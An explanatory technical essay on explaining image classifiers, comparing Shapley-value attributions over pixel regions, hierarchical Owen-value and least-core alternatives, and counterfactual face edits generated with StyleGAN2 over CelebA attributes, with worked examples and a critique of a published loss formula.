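# Explaining image classifiers with Shapley values over annotated attributes and counterfactual images

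## Background: attribution, the Shapley value and counterfactual images

An image classifier takes in the pixels of an image and outputs a score for each label it can assign. Feature attribution divides one of these scores among features of the image, giving each feature a number for its share in the prediction. The features can be pixels, which gives a map laid over the image, or properties that people have labelled, such as "young" or "blond hair", which gives a short list of properties with a number for each. To get such a list, researchers combine the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint gain among players, and a neural network that can redraw a face with chosen properties changed.

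In *Human-Interpretable Model Explainability on High-Dimensional Data*, de Mijolla, Frye and colleagues (2020) applied several pixel-based methods to one prediction of a network that rates faces as attractive or not. The resulting maps differed from one another, and a reader could not tell from any of them whether the person's gender, age or ethnicity had influenced the decision. In *Combining Counterfactuals With Shapley Values To Explain Image Models*, Lahiri, Alipour and colleagues (2022) built a pipeline that explains predictions in terms of such attributes. It edits a face attribute by attribute, runs the classifier on each edited version, and divides the change in score among the attributes.

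### Scores and attributions

A classifier is a function f that maps an image x to K numbers, one for each label. In *Seeing Through Distractions*, Nagarajan, Yamauchi and Kera (2026) take these numbers to be logits, which are raw scores that can be negative, and the label with the largest logit is the prediction. Each explanation is for the score of one label, chosen in advance. The choice of label matters because the same feature can raise the score for one label and lower it for another.

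Shapley values also depend on the scale of the score. Kumar and Chandran (2021), in *Is Shapley Explanation for a model unique?*, explained the same model three times, with its output expressed as a probability, as log-odds and as a yes-or-no decision. The explanations differed in the signs of some attributions and in which feature was most important.

The target classifier is the model whose predictions we want to explain, and the attribute classifier is a separate model that predicts the labelled properties of an image. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) defines an attribution as a list with one signed number per feature. Most methods aim for numbers that add up to f(x) − f(x′), where x′ is the reference to which we compare the prediction. The reference can be a blank image, the average over a dataset or one particular other image.

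### The Shapley value

The mathematician Lloyd Shapley published his rule in 1953, for games in which players gain by cooperating. A game in this sense consists of a set N of n players and a value function v. A coalition is any subset S of the players, and the value function assigns a number v(S) to each coalition, including v(none) for the coalition without members. Shapley (1967), in *The "Value of the Game" as a Tool in Theoretical Economics*, gives a form of the rule that is convenient for calculation. Line the players up in a random order, all orders being equally likely. Credit each player with the amount by which v rises when that player joins those already in line, and average this amount over all orders. As a sum over coalitions, the Shapley value of player i is

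$$\phi_i(v)=\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\bigr]$$

where |S| is the number of players in S. The bracket is the marginal contribution of i to S. The fraction is the probability that exactly the members of S stand ahead of i in the line: they can stand in |S|! orders, the players behind i in (n − |S| − 1)! orders, and there are n! orders of everyone. With three players the weights are 1/3 for joining nobody, 1/6 for joining either of the others alone, and 1/3 for joining both.

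For example, suppose the players are two attributes, blond hair (A) and heavy make-up (B). The target classifier gives an unedited face a score of 0.20. The score is 0.50 if only A is changed, 0.30 if only B is changed, and 0.90 if both are changed. The edits can be made in only two orders, A then B or B then A.

| Order of the edits | A adds | B adds | Total rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, then B | 0.50 − 0.20 = 0.30 | 0.90 − 0.50 = 0.40 | 0.70 |
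| B, then A | 0.90 − 0.30 = 0.60 | 0.30 − 0.20 = 0.10 | 0.70 |
| Average | 0.45 | 0.25 | 0.70 |

The Shapley value gives A 0.45 and B 0.25, which together make up the whole rise from 0.20 to 0.90. Changing A alone adds 0.30, and changing B alone adds 0.10. The remaining 0.30 appears only when both are changed, and the Shapley value splits it evenly. A's 0.45 is therefore a share of a joint result and need not match the effect of any edit. Changing A adds 0.30 on the original face and 0.60 on a face where B has already changed.

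The case for this way of splitting rests on four axioms, which Sarpong and Commey set out as follows, here with v(none) allowed to differ from zero:

- Efficiency: the shares add up to v(N) − v(none).
- Symmetry: two players who add the same amount to every coalition that contains neither of them receive equal shares.
- Null player: a player who changes the value of no coalition receives zero.
- Linearity: if one game is a weighted sum of two others, each player's share in it is the same weighted sum of that player's shares in the two.

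Shapley's theorem states that, for a given finite set of players, the formula above is the only rule that satisfies all four axioms on every game with v(none) = 0. Sobolev, in the *Encyclopedia of Mathematics* entry *Shapley value*, instead lists Shapley's original three axioms, the first of which covers both efficiency and the null player. In the example, v(none) = 0.20, so the theorem does not apply directly. Subtracting 0.20 from every coalition's value gives 0, 0.30, 0.10 and 0.70 and leaves the marginal contributions unchanged.

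The proof of uniqueness uses "unanimity games". In the unanimity game for a non-empty group T of players, a coalition is worth 1 if it contains all of T and 0 otherwise. Players outside T change nothing, so the null-player axiom gives them zero. Symmetry and efficiency then require the players in T to share the 1 equally. Every game with v(none) = 0 is a weighted sum of unanimity games in exactly one way, so linearity determines the shares in every other game. In the example, the weights are 0.30 for the game of A alone, 0.10 for the game of B alone and 0.30 for the game of the pair. A therefore gets 0.30 plus half of 0.30, or 0.45, and B gets 0.10 plus half of 0.30, or 0.25. *Unifying Attribution-Based Explanations Using Functional Decomposition* (2024) proves the theorem the same way.

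Lahiri and colleagues describe efficiency, symmetry and the null player axiom but omit linearity. The formula they use also satisfies linearity, but the other three axioms alone do not determine a unique rule. For example, dividing the rise equally among all players who are not null satisfies all three and gives A and B 0.35 each. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) makes a similar point about three axioms, noting that for any two of them, some other rule satisfies both but violates the third.

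Calculating Shapley values exactly requires the value of every coalition, and n players form 2ⁿ coalitions. Sarpong and Commey put the practical limit at about 20 features, which form more than a million coalitions. An image has thousands of pixels, so anyone who treats pixels as players must group them or estimate the average from a sample of orders. Lahiri and colleagues use five attributes, which form 32 coalitions, so the classifier has to score 32 images.

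### What a missing feature is worth

In the economic games for which Shapley devised the rule, the situation determines the worth of each coalition. In one of his examples, a landlord owns a cornfield and peasants own only their labour. A coalition of peasants without the landlord harvests nothing, so its value is zero. A classifier, however, takes a complete image and has no built-in score for a face with its hair colour missing. Anyone computing Shapley values for a classifier must therefore first choose a value function, which defines what it means for an attribute to be absent.

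Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020), in *Explaining by Removing*, brought 26 explanation methods under one framework and found that they represent missing features in several ways. Some replace a missing feature with a neutral value, some average over many possible values, and others train a separate model for each subset of features. For pixels, the neutral value may be zero or a dataset mean, as in *Owen-based Semantics and Hierarchy-Aware Explanation (O-Shap)* (2026).

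*The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* (Sundararajan and Najmi, 2019) compares three value functions that leave the model unchanged. With a fixed baseline, v(S) is the model's score when the features in S come from the input being explained and all others come from one reference input. With a random baseline, v(S) is the average of such scores over many reference inputs drawn from a distribution. With a conditional expectation, v(S) is the average score over the cases that agree with the input on the features in S. The two averages are equal when the features are independent; otherwise, Sarpong and Commey note, they lead to different Shapley values.

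Even within one kind of value function, changing the reference can change the attributions. Sarpong and Commey take the function f(x₁, x₂) = x₁x₂ at the point (1, 1), where its value is 1. With the reference (0, 0), changing either feature alone leaves the value at 0, so each receives 1/2. With the reference (1, 0), the first feature has the same value in the input as in the reference, so it receives 0 and the second receives 1. Both answers are correct for their reference. According to *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026), tabular data rarely contain a neutral reference point, and switching between zero, the mean and the median can fundamentally alter the attributions. Shapley's theorem gives one division for each game but does not determine which game to use.

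### Generators and latent vectors

Painting over pixels does not remove an attribute such as a person's age, so computing v(S) for attributes requires a version of the image in which the attributes in S have changed and the others have not. Researchers obtain it from a generator, a trained network that turns a latent vector (a list of numbers) into an image. Moving the vector in certain directions produces recognisable changes, such as an older face or fairer hair.

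Lahiri and colleagues use StyleGAN2, a generator that produces realistic, high-resolution pictures. Its mapping network first converts the latent vector into an intermediate latent vector. They consider the space of these intermediate vectors more regular and therefore look for attributes there. Their own small network, the shift predictor, changes a face's latent vector to increase or decrease chosen attributes, and the generator produces the resulting image. The faces in their experiments also come from StyleGAN2, so each face's latent vector is known from the start.

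A latent vector for a real photograph has to be computed, so the framework of de Mijolla and colleagues needs a mapping from the image to a small set of meaningful features and an approximate mapping back. The framework also allows image-to-image translation, in which a network alters selected properties of a picture without an explicit compressed representation. With either method, an edit to one attribute may also change another, a fault called entanglement.

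### The CelebA face dataset

Lahiri and colleagues and de Mijolla and colleagues both test their methods on CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs introduced in *Deep Learning Face Attributes in the Wild* (2014). It contains 202,599 images of 10,177 people, according to *A Survey of Deep Facial Attribute Analysis* (2018). Each image comes with the positions of five facial landmarks and 40 binary labels, each recording whether an attribute is present. Lahiri and colleagues give the number of labels as 39, which is probably a mistake. The usual split uses the images of the first 8,000 people (about 160,000 images) for training, those of another 1,000 people for validation, and the rest for testing.

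The labels range from "bald" and "big nose" to "attractive", a judgement of taste. Both groups still chose attractiveness as the label their target classifier predicts. De Mijolla and colleagues call it banal and say they picked it because many other attributes influence it, including sensitive ones such as gender, age and skin tone. Lahiri and colleagues explain their classifier's predictions using the labels for youth, heavy make-up, blond hair, baldness and maleness.

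Although the collection is large, it is poorly suited to finding natural comparisons. *From A Glance to "Gotcha"* (2020) reports 115,114 distinct combinations of the 40 labels, with fewer than two photographs per combination on average and only 358 for the most frequent one. Two photographs of one person that differ only in hair colour will be very hard to find, which is a good reason to generate the second.

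### Three meanings of "counterfactual"

The literature uses the word "counterfactual" for at least three things, and a result about one need not hold for the others.

For Lahiri and colleagues, a counterfactual image is a generated version of an image with specified changes to its attributes, such as more baldness and less make-up. The rest of the image is meant to stay the same. The Shapley value then divides the resulting change in the classifier's prediction among the attributes.

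In other work, a counterfactual is the smallest change to an input that flips the prediction. These methods choose a target label first, then search for an edit that produces it. De Mijolla and colleagues mention work of this kind, which generates feature values that alter the model's prediction. A user learns from such a search what change would have been enough for a different decision. The search does not divide the score among the features, and it can miss an attribute that matters to the classifier if a smaller edit to something else changes the prediction.

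In causal inference, "counterfactual" refers to the outcome of an intervention. One starts from a causal model, which is a set of assumptions about which attributes influence which, then changes one attribute and works out what else changes as a result. If the model contains an arrow from age to baldness, an intervention that makes a man older may also make him lose some hair. Someone editing an image to change only his age would count the hair loss as a mistake. Sarpong and Commey stress this distinction. They write that most attribution methods compute associations relative to a chosen reference, and that these associations have a causal meaning only under assumptions about how the data arose, which researchers rarely state and which hold even more rarely.

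Covert and colleagues use "counterfactual" even more broadly, describing the removal of a feature as "subtractive counterfactual reasoning". By that definition, every method that blanks out pixels is also counterfactual.

### The competing approaches

Researchers disagree about what the players should be, what the reference should be, and whether dividing a score is the right aim. *Owen-based Semantics and Hierarchy-Aware Explanation (O-Shap)* treats parts of the picture as the players. Nagarajan and colleagues also work with pixels and groups of pixels, although they doubt that the Shapley value is always the best way to divide the score among them. Lahiri and colleagues take annotated attributes as players and compare the original image with one edited counterpart because, in their view, an "average" image may not be a sensible thing to compare with. De Mijolla and colleagues also attribute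 to meaningful features, but they average over the dataset. They give features outside the coalition values from other images, so the explanation compares a prediction with the classifier's average behavior. Dash, Balasubramanian and Sharma, whose 2022 work on bias in image classifiers Lahiri and colleagues cite, use causal models to study the effect of an intervention. Lahiri and colleagues name a causal shift predictor as their next step, to avoid edits that follow spurious correlations between attributes.

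## The case for attributing to pixels and image regions

An image classifier receives only pixels, so anything that influences its score must do so through them. This is the main reason to treat pixels, or regions of pixels, as the players. Hiding a region and running the classifier again measures what that region contributes. This requires no attribute labels and no trained generator, whose errors could be mistaken for the classifier's behaviour.

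Attributing predictions to regions can also reveal evidence that no one thought to label. Nagarajan and colleagues cite earlier work in which a classifier for wolves and huskies relied on background snow, and other work in which explanation maps exposed models that relied on source tags in the picture instead of the object. A list of annotated attributes would have missed both faults unless it included snow and source tags. With a map, a person can judge whether the highlighted region should matter.

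### Hiding pixels

When the players are regions, v(S) is the classifier's score for an image in which only the regions in S are visible. The simplest way to hide the others is to paint them a fixed colour. *ShapBPT* (Rashid, Amparore and colleagues, 2026) used a uniform grey to explain a standard object classifier, and Nagarajan and colleagues used the average colour of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Another option is blurring, which keeps a region's broad colours but removes its detail. A third is inpainting, in which a trained network fills the gap with plausible content, such as more background where an object stood.

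Prediction difference analysis instead uses the conditional expectation described earlier. As Sarpong and Commey note, this requires a model of which values the hidden pixels are likely to take, and obtaining one is much harder than filling the pixels with grey.

Occlusion, the oldest and simplest of these methods, slides a patch across the image and records how far the score falls at each position. As Sarpong and Commey point out, it computes each patch's marginal contribution only to an otherwise complete image. In the earlier example of blond hair and heavy make-up, the same rule would give A 0.60 and B 0.40, which add up to 1.00 although the score rose by only 0.70. Shapley values add up to the actual rise, but they take much more computation.

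### Grouping pixels

A 224 by 224 image, a common input size, has 50,176 pixels. They form 2^50,176 coalitions, a number with 15,105 digits. Grouping the pixels into larger players reduces the number of coalitions.

A regular grid is the easiest choice. Nagarajan and colleagues divided each image into an 8 by 8 grid of patches, each 28 by 28 pixels. Even these 64 players form about 18 quintillion coalitions, so they drew 100 random orders per image and averaged the resulting 6,400 changes in score. A grid doesn't depend on what is in the picture, so one patch may contain half an ear and some grass.

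LIME, a method from 2016, instead uses a segmentation algorithm to divide the image into superpixels, patches of similar colour and texture. It then fits a simple linear model to the classifier's scores for many partly hidden versions of the image. The superpixels stay fixed, so if one contains both part of the object and some background, the explanation cannot separate the two.

Hierarchical methods can refine their regions as they go. They use the Owen value, a relative of the Shapley value from 1977 for players who belong to groups. For a hierarchy in which each region T splits into two parts, T₁ and T₂, Rashid and colleagues give the following rule for a pixel i in T₁:

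$$\Omega_i(Q,T)=\tfrac12\,\Omega_i(Q\cup T_2,\,T_1)+\tfrac12\,\Omega_i(Q,\,T_1)$$

Here Q is the part of the image outside T that is already visible. The rule averages two cases, one with the neighbouring part T₂ visible and one with it hidden, and then repeats the step inside T₁. When it reaches a region that it does not split further, it divides the change in score from revealing that region equally among its pixels.

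Suppose an image splits into a left and a right half, and the left half splits again into a top and a bottom quarter. The top quarter can be revealed when nothing else is visible, when only the bottom quarter is, when only the right half is, or when both are. The Owen value weights these four cases equally, at 1/4 each, whereas the Shapley value would weight them 1/3, 1/6, 1/6 and 1/3. For the right half, the Owen value considers only two cases, with the left half either fully visible or fully hidden. It averages over only those orders in which the two left quarters are revealed one right after the other.

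Skipping the other orders saves classifier runs, but the number needed still grows in proportion to 4^d, where d is the number of successive splits. A balanced hierarchy has 2^d regions at that depth, and each can appear in 2^d contexts. In practice, the software has a fixed number of runs and always splits the region with the largest total attribution next. The choice of hierarchy therefore matters, because if isolating the object takes too many splits, the software will use up its runs before it gets there.

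The widely used SHAP Partition Explainer cuts each rectangle in half along its longer side, whatever the picture contains. Rashid and colleagues build their hierarchy from the image itself. They start with single pixels and repeatedly merge the two adjacent regions that minimise the product of the merged region's squared colour range, its area and the square root of its perimeter. Areas of uniform colour merge early and stay together until late in the splitting, so a few splits can separate a bird from the water behind it.

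The researchers compared this method with SHAP's rectangles, LIME and several gradient-based methods in seven experiments. Some measures used only the classifier, such as how fast its score rises as the most highly credited pixels appear. Others measured the overlap between the map and a human outline of the object. The new method performed best on average, and it beat most of the others with only 100 classifier runs per image. One experiment used 400 CelebA faces and a network that predicts features such as brown hair and eyeglasses. The maps in that experiment also showed which regions raised the score and which lowered it.

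The overlap results need some caution because regions that follow colour boundaries will tend to fit an object's outline whether or not the classifier uses the whole object. Rashid and colleagues concede that a classifier's evidence may not coincide with the outlined object, but argue that this does not bias the comparison because every method faces the same conditions. Even under the same conditions, though, methods that use such regions will tend to score well. Their experiment with an artificial model is a better test, since the model's score is the visible fraction of the outlined object and the outline is therefore the correct answer.

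They also asked 20 people to rank four maps for each of four images by how much each map helped them understand the prediction. The new method came first in 51% of the rankings, Grad-CAM (which derives a heat map from the network's internal activations) in 33%, LIME in 10% and SHAP's rectangles in 6%. The participants had no way of checking which map accurately described the classifier, so the rankings measure only how helpful they found the maps.

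### Objections to pixel maps

Grouping pixels into regions makes the calculation possible, but it does not make the regions meaningful. De Mijolla and colleagues object that a single pixel's importance means nothing to a reader, who can only look for a pattern in thousands of numbers. Larger regions are easier to recognise, but each has several properties. A map that highlights someone's hair does not show whether its colour, length or texture mattered.

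They illustrate the problem with a network that recognises textures such as "banded" and "woven". From the pixel maps, they could see where the evidence was but found it difficult to judge whether colours, shapes or textures drove the predictions. When they instead divided the score among spatial frequencies, from coarse shapes to fine repeated detail, clear peaks appeared at the high frequencies of the regular patterns.

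A second objection is that masking and blurring tend to produce images that differ statistically from the natural examples in the dataset, as *Photorealistic Inpainting for Perturbation-based Explanations in Ecological Monitoring* (2025) notes. If the score falls when a grey square covers a dog's head, the cause may be the missing head or the unfamiliar square. This problem is worse for Shapley values than for plain occlusion, because most coalitions leave a large part of the image hidden.

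Geiger, Wagner and colleagues (2025), in *On the notion of missingness for path attribution explainability methods*, met this difficulty when they tested explanations of medical images. They replaced the pixels that each attribution map ranked highest and measured how fast the classifier's confidence fell. The results changed with the replacement value. As a check, they removed all attribution outside the region that annotators had marked as diseased from one map, but the edited map was not consistently among the best. Either the classifier uses information outside the marked region, or its confidence falls simply because the altered images are so unfamiliar. The researchers could not distinguish between these explanations with this experiment, and they stopped treating such tests as a measure of whether explanations are medically meaningful.

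Inpainting produces more natural images, but the network may restore the object it was meant to remove. *Inpainting Insights* (2026) describes a photograph in which LIME's superpixels covered three rose hips but left traces of them at the border. The inpainting network LaMa reconstructed the rose hips from these traces. Widening the mask before filling it solved the problem in the examples shown, and the classifier's confidence then dropped significantly. Even so, inpainting reintroduces a generator and its errors, which the region-based approach was meant to avoid.

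For questions about faces, the most important objection is that some properties have no location. Age shows in the skin, the hair and the shape of the face, and no region contains a person's gender. De Mijolla and colleagues report two tests that together show how far this objection applies. They trained the same small network architecture on two CelebA labels, "mouth slightly open" and "attractive", and applied pixel-based methods to both classifiers.

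For "mouth slightly open", the maps correctly highlighted the area around the mouth. For "attractive", the maps disagreed and left the influence of age and gender unclear, whereas an explanation in terms of attributes gave the researchers numbers for both. Both labels are split almost evenly between yes and no in the data, so imbalance cannot explain the difference. However, the classifier was 91.8% accurate for the mouth and only 78.7% for attractiveness, and the less accurate one may have relied on weaker and more scattered evidence. A good map is also easier to recognise for the mouth, because everyone knows where a mouth is. Still, even a perfect map for "attractive" would only highlight parts of the face, and the reader would have to guess which property of those parts affected the classification.

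### Counterfactual images as references

Geiger and colleagues keep the pixel map but change the reference. They use Integrated Gradients, which moves from a reference image x′ to the actual image x in a straight line and adds up how sensitive the score is to each pixel along the way:

$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x,x')=(x_i-x'_i)\int_0^1\frac{\partial f\bigl(x'+\alpha(x-x')\bigr)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

The attributions add up to f(x) − f(x′), as Shapley values do, but the method changes all pixels together and never forms coalitions. Its weakness is that it multiplies the integral by x_i − x′_i, which is zero for a black pixel when the reference is black. The pixel then receives no credit, even if the classifier responds to its blackness. This happens in medicine, where a collapsed lung can appear as a dark area on an X-ray and some swallowing disorders show up as missing pressure in recordings from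 the oesophagus.

The researchers therefore generate a healthy version of each patient's image and use it as the reference. One of their two generators encodes the image as a latent vector and adjusts the vector until the classifier's confidence that the image is healthy reaches 99%. The other adds noise to the image, then removes the noise while steering the result towards the healthy class, without using the classifier. They tested both generators on 80 pressure recordings, 263 chest X-rays and 277 brain scans in which annotators had marked the diseased region. The table gives the share of each map's attribution that fell outside the marked region, so lower is better.

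| Reference | Pressure recordings | Chest X-rays | Brain scans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black image | 0.85 | 0.92 | 0.65 |
| Blurred image | 0.89 | 0.87 | 0.81 |
| 50 random training images | 0.83 | 0.92 | 0.75 |
| One random healthy image | 0.83 | 0.94 | 0.75 |
| Healthy version, first generator | 0.72 | 0.88 | 0.61 |
| Healthy version, second generator | 0.75 | 0.85 | 0.60 |

A healthy version of the same patient's image works better as a reference than an image of another healthy person, which supports making a reference for each case. The gains are moderate, though. Even with the best reference, 60% to 85% of the attribution fell outside the marked region, and on chest X-rays a simple blur did almost as well.

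Part of the gain also comes from the formula itself. A pixel that is the same in both images receives zero, so only what the generator changed can receive credit. If a hospital's tag appears in both the original and the healthy version, it gets no credit, however strongly the classifier responds to it. Weighting the differences between the images by the classifier's sensitivity also helped, removing much of the irrelevant change. Without that weighting, subtracting one image from the other left 87% to 97% of the map outside the marked region.

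The researchers also implanted a tumour-shaped object into half of a set of healthy brain scans and trained a classifier to detect it, so the original of each altered scan was an exact counterfactual. The maps grew worse as the reference moved from this exact image to the generated versions and then to a black image. The quality of the explanation therefore depends on the quality of the generator. The researchers admit that theirs sometimes failed to produce realistic images, especially for chest X-rays.

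### The least core

Nagarajan and colleagues keep the fixed colour for hidden patches and replace the Shapley value. They are concerned with what they call contextual distractors, regions that lower the score when added to an otherwise complete image. Such a region may still raise the score when little else is visible. The Shapley value can give the region positive credit because it averages over both situations.

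Their alternative is the least core, a game theory concept based on the worst-treated coalition instead of the average. Let x(S) be the total credit of the players in S, with v(none) set to zero. The shortfall of S is v(S) − x(S), which is how much less its members receive than they could achieve without the other players. The least core consists of the attributions that add up to v(N) and minimize the largest shortfall.

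*Rethinking Least-Core Computation in Contextual-Distractor Games* (Kera, Yamauchi and Nagarajan, 2026) gives an example with six players. Four useful players add 6, 8, 12 and 14, and two distractors add 5 each. A bonus of 60 applies when all four useful players are present without a distractor. The useful players alone are therefore worth 100, but all six players together are worth only 50.

| Player | Shapley value | Least core, solver's answer | Least core, smallest sum of squares | Least core, nucleolus |
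|---|---|---|---|---|
| Useful, adds 6 | 7 | 6 | 17.5 | 13.5 |
| Useful, adds 8 | 9 | 8 | 17.5 | 15.5 |
| Useful, adds 12 | 13 | 12 | 17.5 | 19.5 |
| Useful, adds 14 | 15 | 44 | 17.5 | 21.5 |
| Distractor 1 | 3 | 5 | −10 | −10 |
| Distractor 2 | 3 | −25 | −10 | −10 |
| Largest shortfall | 56 | 30 | 30 | 30 |

A distractor destroys the bonus only if it arrives fifth, right after the four useful players. This happens in one of every 30 orders and lowers its average contribution by 60/30 = 2, so its Shapley value is 5 − 2 = 3. The four useful players receive 44 in total, which is 56 less than they are worth alone. The least core raises their total to 70 and lowers the distractors' total to −20. The distractors alone are worth 10, so each group now receives 30 less than it is worth alone. Giving either group more would increase the other's shortfall.

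A drawback of the least core is that it can leave several allocations to choose from. The last three columns all belong to it, yet one gives the first distractor a credit of 5 and another gives all useful players the same amount. Choosing among them requires a further rule. One such rule, the nucleolus, goes on to minimise the second-largest shortfall, then the third and so on. It keeps the useful players in the right order but takes a lot of computation.

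The least core also limits the credit of a harmful region D. If ε is the largest shortfall, the rest of the image must receive at least its own worth minus ε, which leaves D with

$$x(D)\le v(N)-v(N\setminus D)+\varepsilon$$

In the example, this is 50 − 100 + 30 = −20. But when ε is larger than the harm D does, the limit is positive and D can still receive positive credit.

To test the idea on images, Nagarajan and colleagues trained classifiers to recognise dogs, cats and birds after adding a red marker to every dog picture, 30% of the cat pictures and no bird pictures. They then explained the "cat" score for correctly classified cat pictures with a marker, selecting those in which the marker raised the score when little of the cat was visible and lowered it when much of the cat was visible. For the network ResNet-50, the marker's patches received an average Shapley value of 0.220 and an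 average least-core credit of 0.041. For the vision transformer ViT-B/16, the figures were 0.419 and −0.221.

They also looked for distractors in ordinary ImageNet photographs and found 354 for ResNet-50 and 108 for the transformer. In one photograph of a stove, adding the fire to a largely visible scene lowered the "stove" score from 9.00 to 7.80, but the fire's Shapley value was 3.60 and its least-core credit was 0.85. The Shapley value exceeded the least-core credit for 82.5% of the distractors for ResNet-50 and 80.6% for the transformer, compared with 33.1% and 40.5% of randomly placed control regions. The researchers had selected the distractors for their change of sign, so these results do not describe ImageNet images in general. The distractors' average least-core credit was positive, at 1.262 for ResNet-50 and 1.645 for the transformer, so the least core reduced their credit but did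 not, on average, mark them as harmful.

Whether the Shapley value is wrong about the fire depends on the question being asked. The fire raises the score when little else of the stove is visible, and an average over all contexts should reflect that. When the researchers treated the whole marker as one player and gave more weight to nearly complete images, the marker's average credit fell towards the least-core figure, and it fell below that figure at the heaviest weighting they tried. Much of the disagreement is therefore about how much weight nearly complete images should have.

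The least core is also hard to compute, since every coalition adds a constraint. For the 64 patches of the marker test, Nagarajan and colleagues sampled 6,400 coalitions by including each patch with probability 1/2, so a typical coalition contains about half the image. The limit on x(D) above relies on the constraint for the complete image without D. Sampling this way will almost never include that coalition, so the attributions they computed may not satisfy the limit. Kera and colleagues found in their artificial games that sampling coalitions can make harmful players harder to identify even when useful ones remain easy to find.

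## The case for comparing an image with one edited counterpart

Methods that attribute a classifier's prediction to image regions usually have to hide part of the image, and the classifier may respond to the unfamiliar result. Lahiri and colleagues instead compare the original face with one edited version, so the classifier always receives a complete face, and the reader can look at both faces alongside the attributions.

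### The argument for contrast

People who ask for an explanation often have a comparison in mind. *Contrastive, Causal, and Game Theoretic Explanations to Understand Multi-Modal Models* (Lahiri, 2023) gives the example of a model that approves one person's loan and rejects another's, although their finances look similar. The rejected applicant wants to know why the decisions differed, and a list of everything the model considered would not answer that.

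Lahiri and colleagues draw on research into human explanation for this point, including a 2017 paper by De Graaf and Malle on how people explain actions. They argue that attribution numbers alone give the reader no second case to compare with and nothing to look at. White, Ngan and colleagues (2023), in *Contrastive counterfactual visual explanations with overdetermination*, similarly hold that a satisfactory explanation should be contrastive, counterfactual and measurable. Their method also compares an image with a contrast image, which a program can generate.

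Shapley values usually explain a prediction by comparing it with the classifier's average prediction. If the average score is 0.50 and one face scores 0.73, the attributions add up to the difference of 0.23, but no particular face corresponds to the 0.50. Even a blend of all the faces would generally get a different score from the average. Lahiri and colleagues conclude that an average prediction does not always correspond to a sensible input, so they use a specific image as the reference instead.

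This argument supports the need for a reference more strongly than it supports any particular reference. An average is also a reference, and it suits someone who wants to know why a face scores higher than most, but it provides no picture. Research on how people explain actions also doesn't establish that people understand a classifier better when they see two faces and five numbers, which would take an experiment with readers.

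Choosing one counterpart also limits the explanation to the difference between the two faces, described in terms of the attributes that someone chose to edit. If the person smiles in both images, smiling is not among the players and receives no share of the difference in the classifier's output, however strongly the classifier responds to smiles.

### From a latent vector to an edited face

To edit a face, the software passes the face's latent vector z and a request such as "more bald, less make-up" to the shift predictor M, which returns a new vector ẑ. The generator G turns ẑ into an image, and the target classifier f scores it. The method needs only the target classifier's scores, so it also works for models that users can query but not inspect. A fourth network, the attribute classifier, estimates the probability of each annotated attribute and guides the training of the shift predictor.

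Lahiri and colleagues use a pretrained generator. They present this as an advantage over earlier methods, which often retrain a generative model, a step that takes considerable resources. In the companion paper, *Explaining Image Classifiers Using Contrastive Counterfactuals in Generative Latent Spaces*, Alipour, Lahiri and colleagues (2022) add that the generator need not be trained on the same images as the target classifier. The researchers train the attribute classifier on the CelebA labels. Both it and the target classifier build on VGG, an older image-recognition network already trained on other images.

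The pipeline edits latent vectors because editing pixels directly tends to fail. Goldwasser and Hooker (2025), in *Unifying Image Counterfactuals and Feature Attributions with Latent-Space Adversarial Attacks*, explain that a search through pixel values can change a network's prediction drastically through changes people cannot see. The attribute classifier would then label a face bald even though it looked no balder. A generator trained on faces turns nearby latent vectors into other faces, so the search is more likely to find a visible change.

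### Training the shift predictor

The shift predictor is a multilayer perceptron, a plain network of fully connected layers. It has to bring about the requested attributes without moving the latent vector further than necessary. Its loss, the quantity that training reduces, has a term for each aim:

$$\mathcal L=\mathcal L_a+\gamma\,\mathcal L_f=\sum_{i\in R}-\hat y_i\log y_i+\gamma\,\lVert\hat z-z\rVert$$

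Here R is the set of attributes in the request, ŷᵢ is the target for attribute i, and yᵢ is the attribute classifier's output for the edited image. The first term, a cross-entropy, is large when a requested attribute is missing from the edited image. The second term is the distance between the old and new latent vectors, multiplied by γ, which Lahiri and colleagues set to 0.09.

Alipour and colleagues give the training algorithm, which repeats these steps:

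1. Draw a batch of latent vectors from a standard normal distribution.
2. For each vector, draw a target of 0 or 1 for every attribute, with equal probability.
3. Pass the vectors and targets to the shift predictor to obtain new vectors.
4. Generate an image from each new vector and run the attribute classifier on it.
5. Average both terms of the loss over the batch.
6. Adjust the shift predictor's parameters to reduce the total.

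The generator and the attribute classifier stay fixed during training. No one has to label the generated faces, because the attribute classifier is used to check whether each edit succeeded. The shift predictor therefore learns what "blond" or "young" means from that classifier's labels, including the wrong ones. The target classifier is not used in training, so one shift predictor can help explain any number of face classifiers.

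A rough calculation shows that γ = 0.09 allows large edits. Suppose an edit raises the attribute classifier's output for blond hair from 0.2 to 0.9. The first term then falls by 1.50, from 1.61 to 0.11. The shift predictor can move the latent vector almost 17 units before the distance penalty cancels that reduction. Two random vectors from the distribution in step 1, each with StyleGAN2's 512 numbers, lie about 32 units apart. If the shift predictor works on these vectors, it can move about half the distance to a random other face to change one attribute.

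### Gaps in the printed account

Both papers leave some details of the shift predictor unclear, most importantly how numbers encode a request. The training targets are 0 or 1, but Lahiri and colleagues give the trained network +1 to increase an attribute, −1 to decrease it and 0 to leave it unchanged.

| Number | Meaning in the training algorithm | Meaning when editing | Attribute term in the printed loss |
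|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | Attribute present | Increase | −log y |
| 0 | Attribute absent | Leave alone | 0 |
| −1 | Does not occur | Decrease | log y |

When the target is 0, the attribute term in the printed formula is zero whatever the new face looks like. Training with this formula would teach the network to add attributes but never to remove them. Only the distance penalty would apply to a target of 0, so in practice the network would learn to leave that attribute unchanged. This matches how the researchers later use 0, but it doesn't explain the −1.

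The formula also works poorly if the software does train with −1. The term becomes log y, which falls without limit as the attribute's probability approaches zero, so the network could keep reducing the loss long after the attribute had vanished. The usual cross-entropy for yes-or-no labels has a second part, −(1 − ŷ) log(1 − y), which penalises the presence of an attribute that should be absent. With this part included, a label of 0 means "remove", so it cannot also mean "leave alone".

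The conflict would disappear if the loss were −log y for an increase, −log(1 − y) for a decrease and zero for an untouched attribute. This would also fit the researchers' statement that they compute the loss only for attributes set in the request. The software probably uses a similar loss, since the published examples include successful decreases. Lahiri's thesis reprints the formula and the algorithm unchanged, but it links to a public code repository where readers can check.

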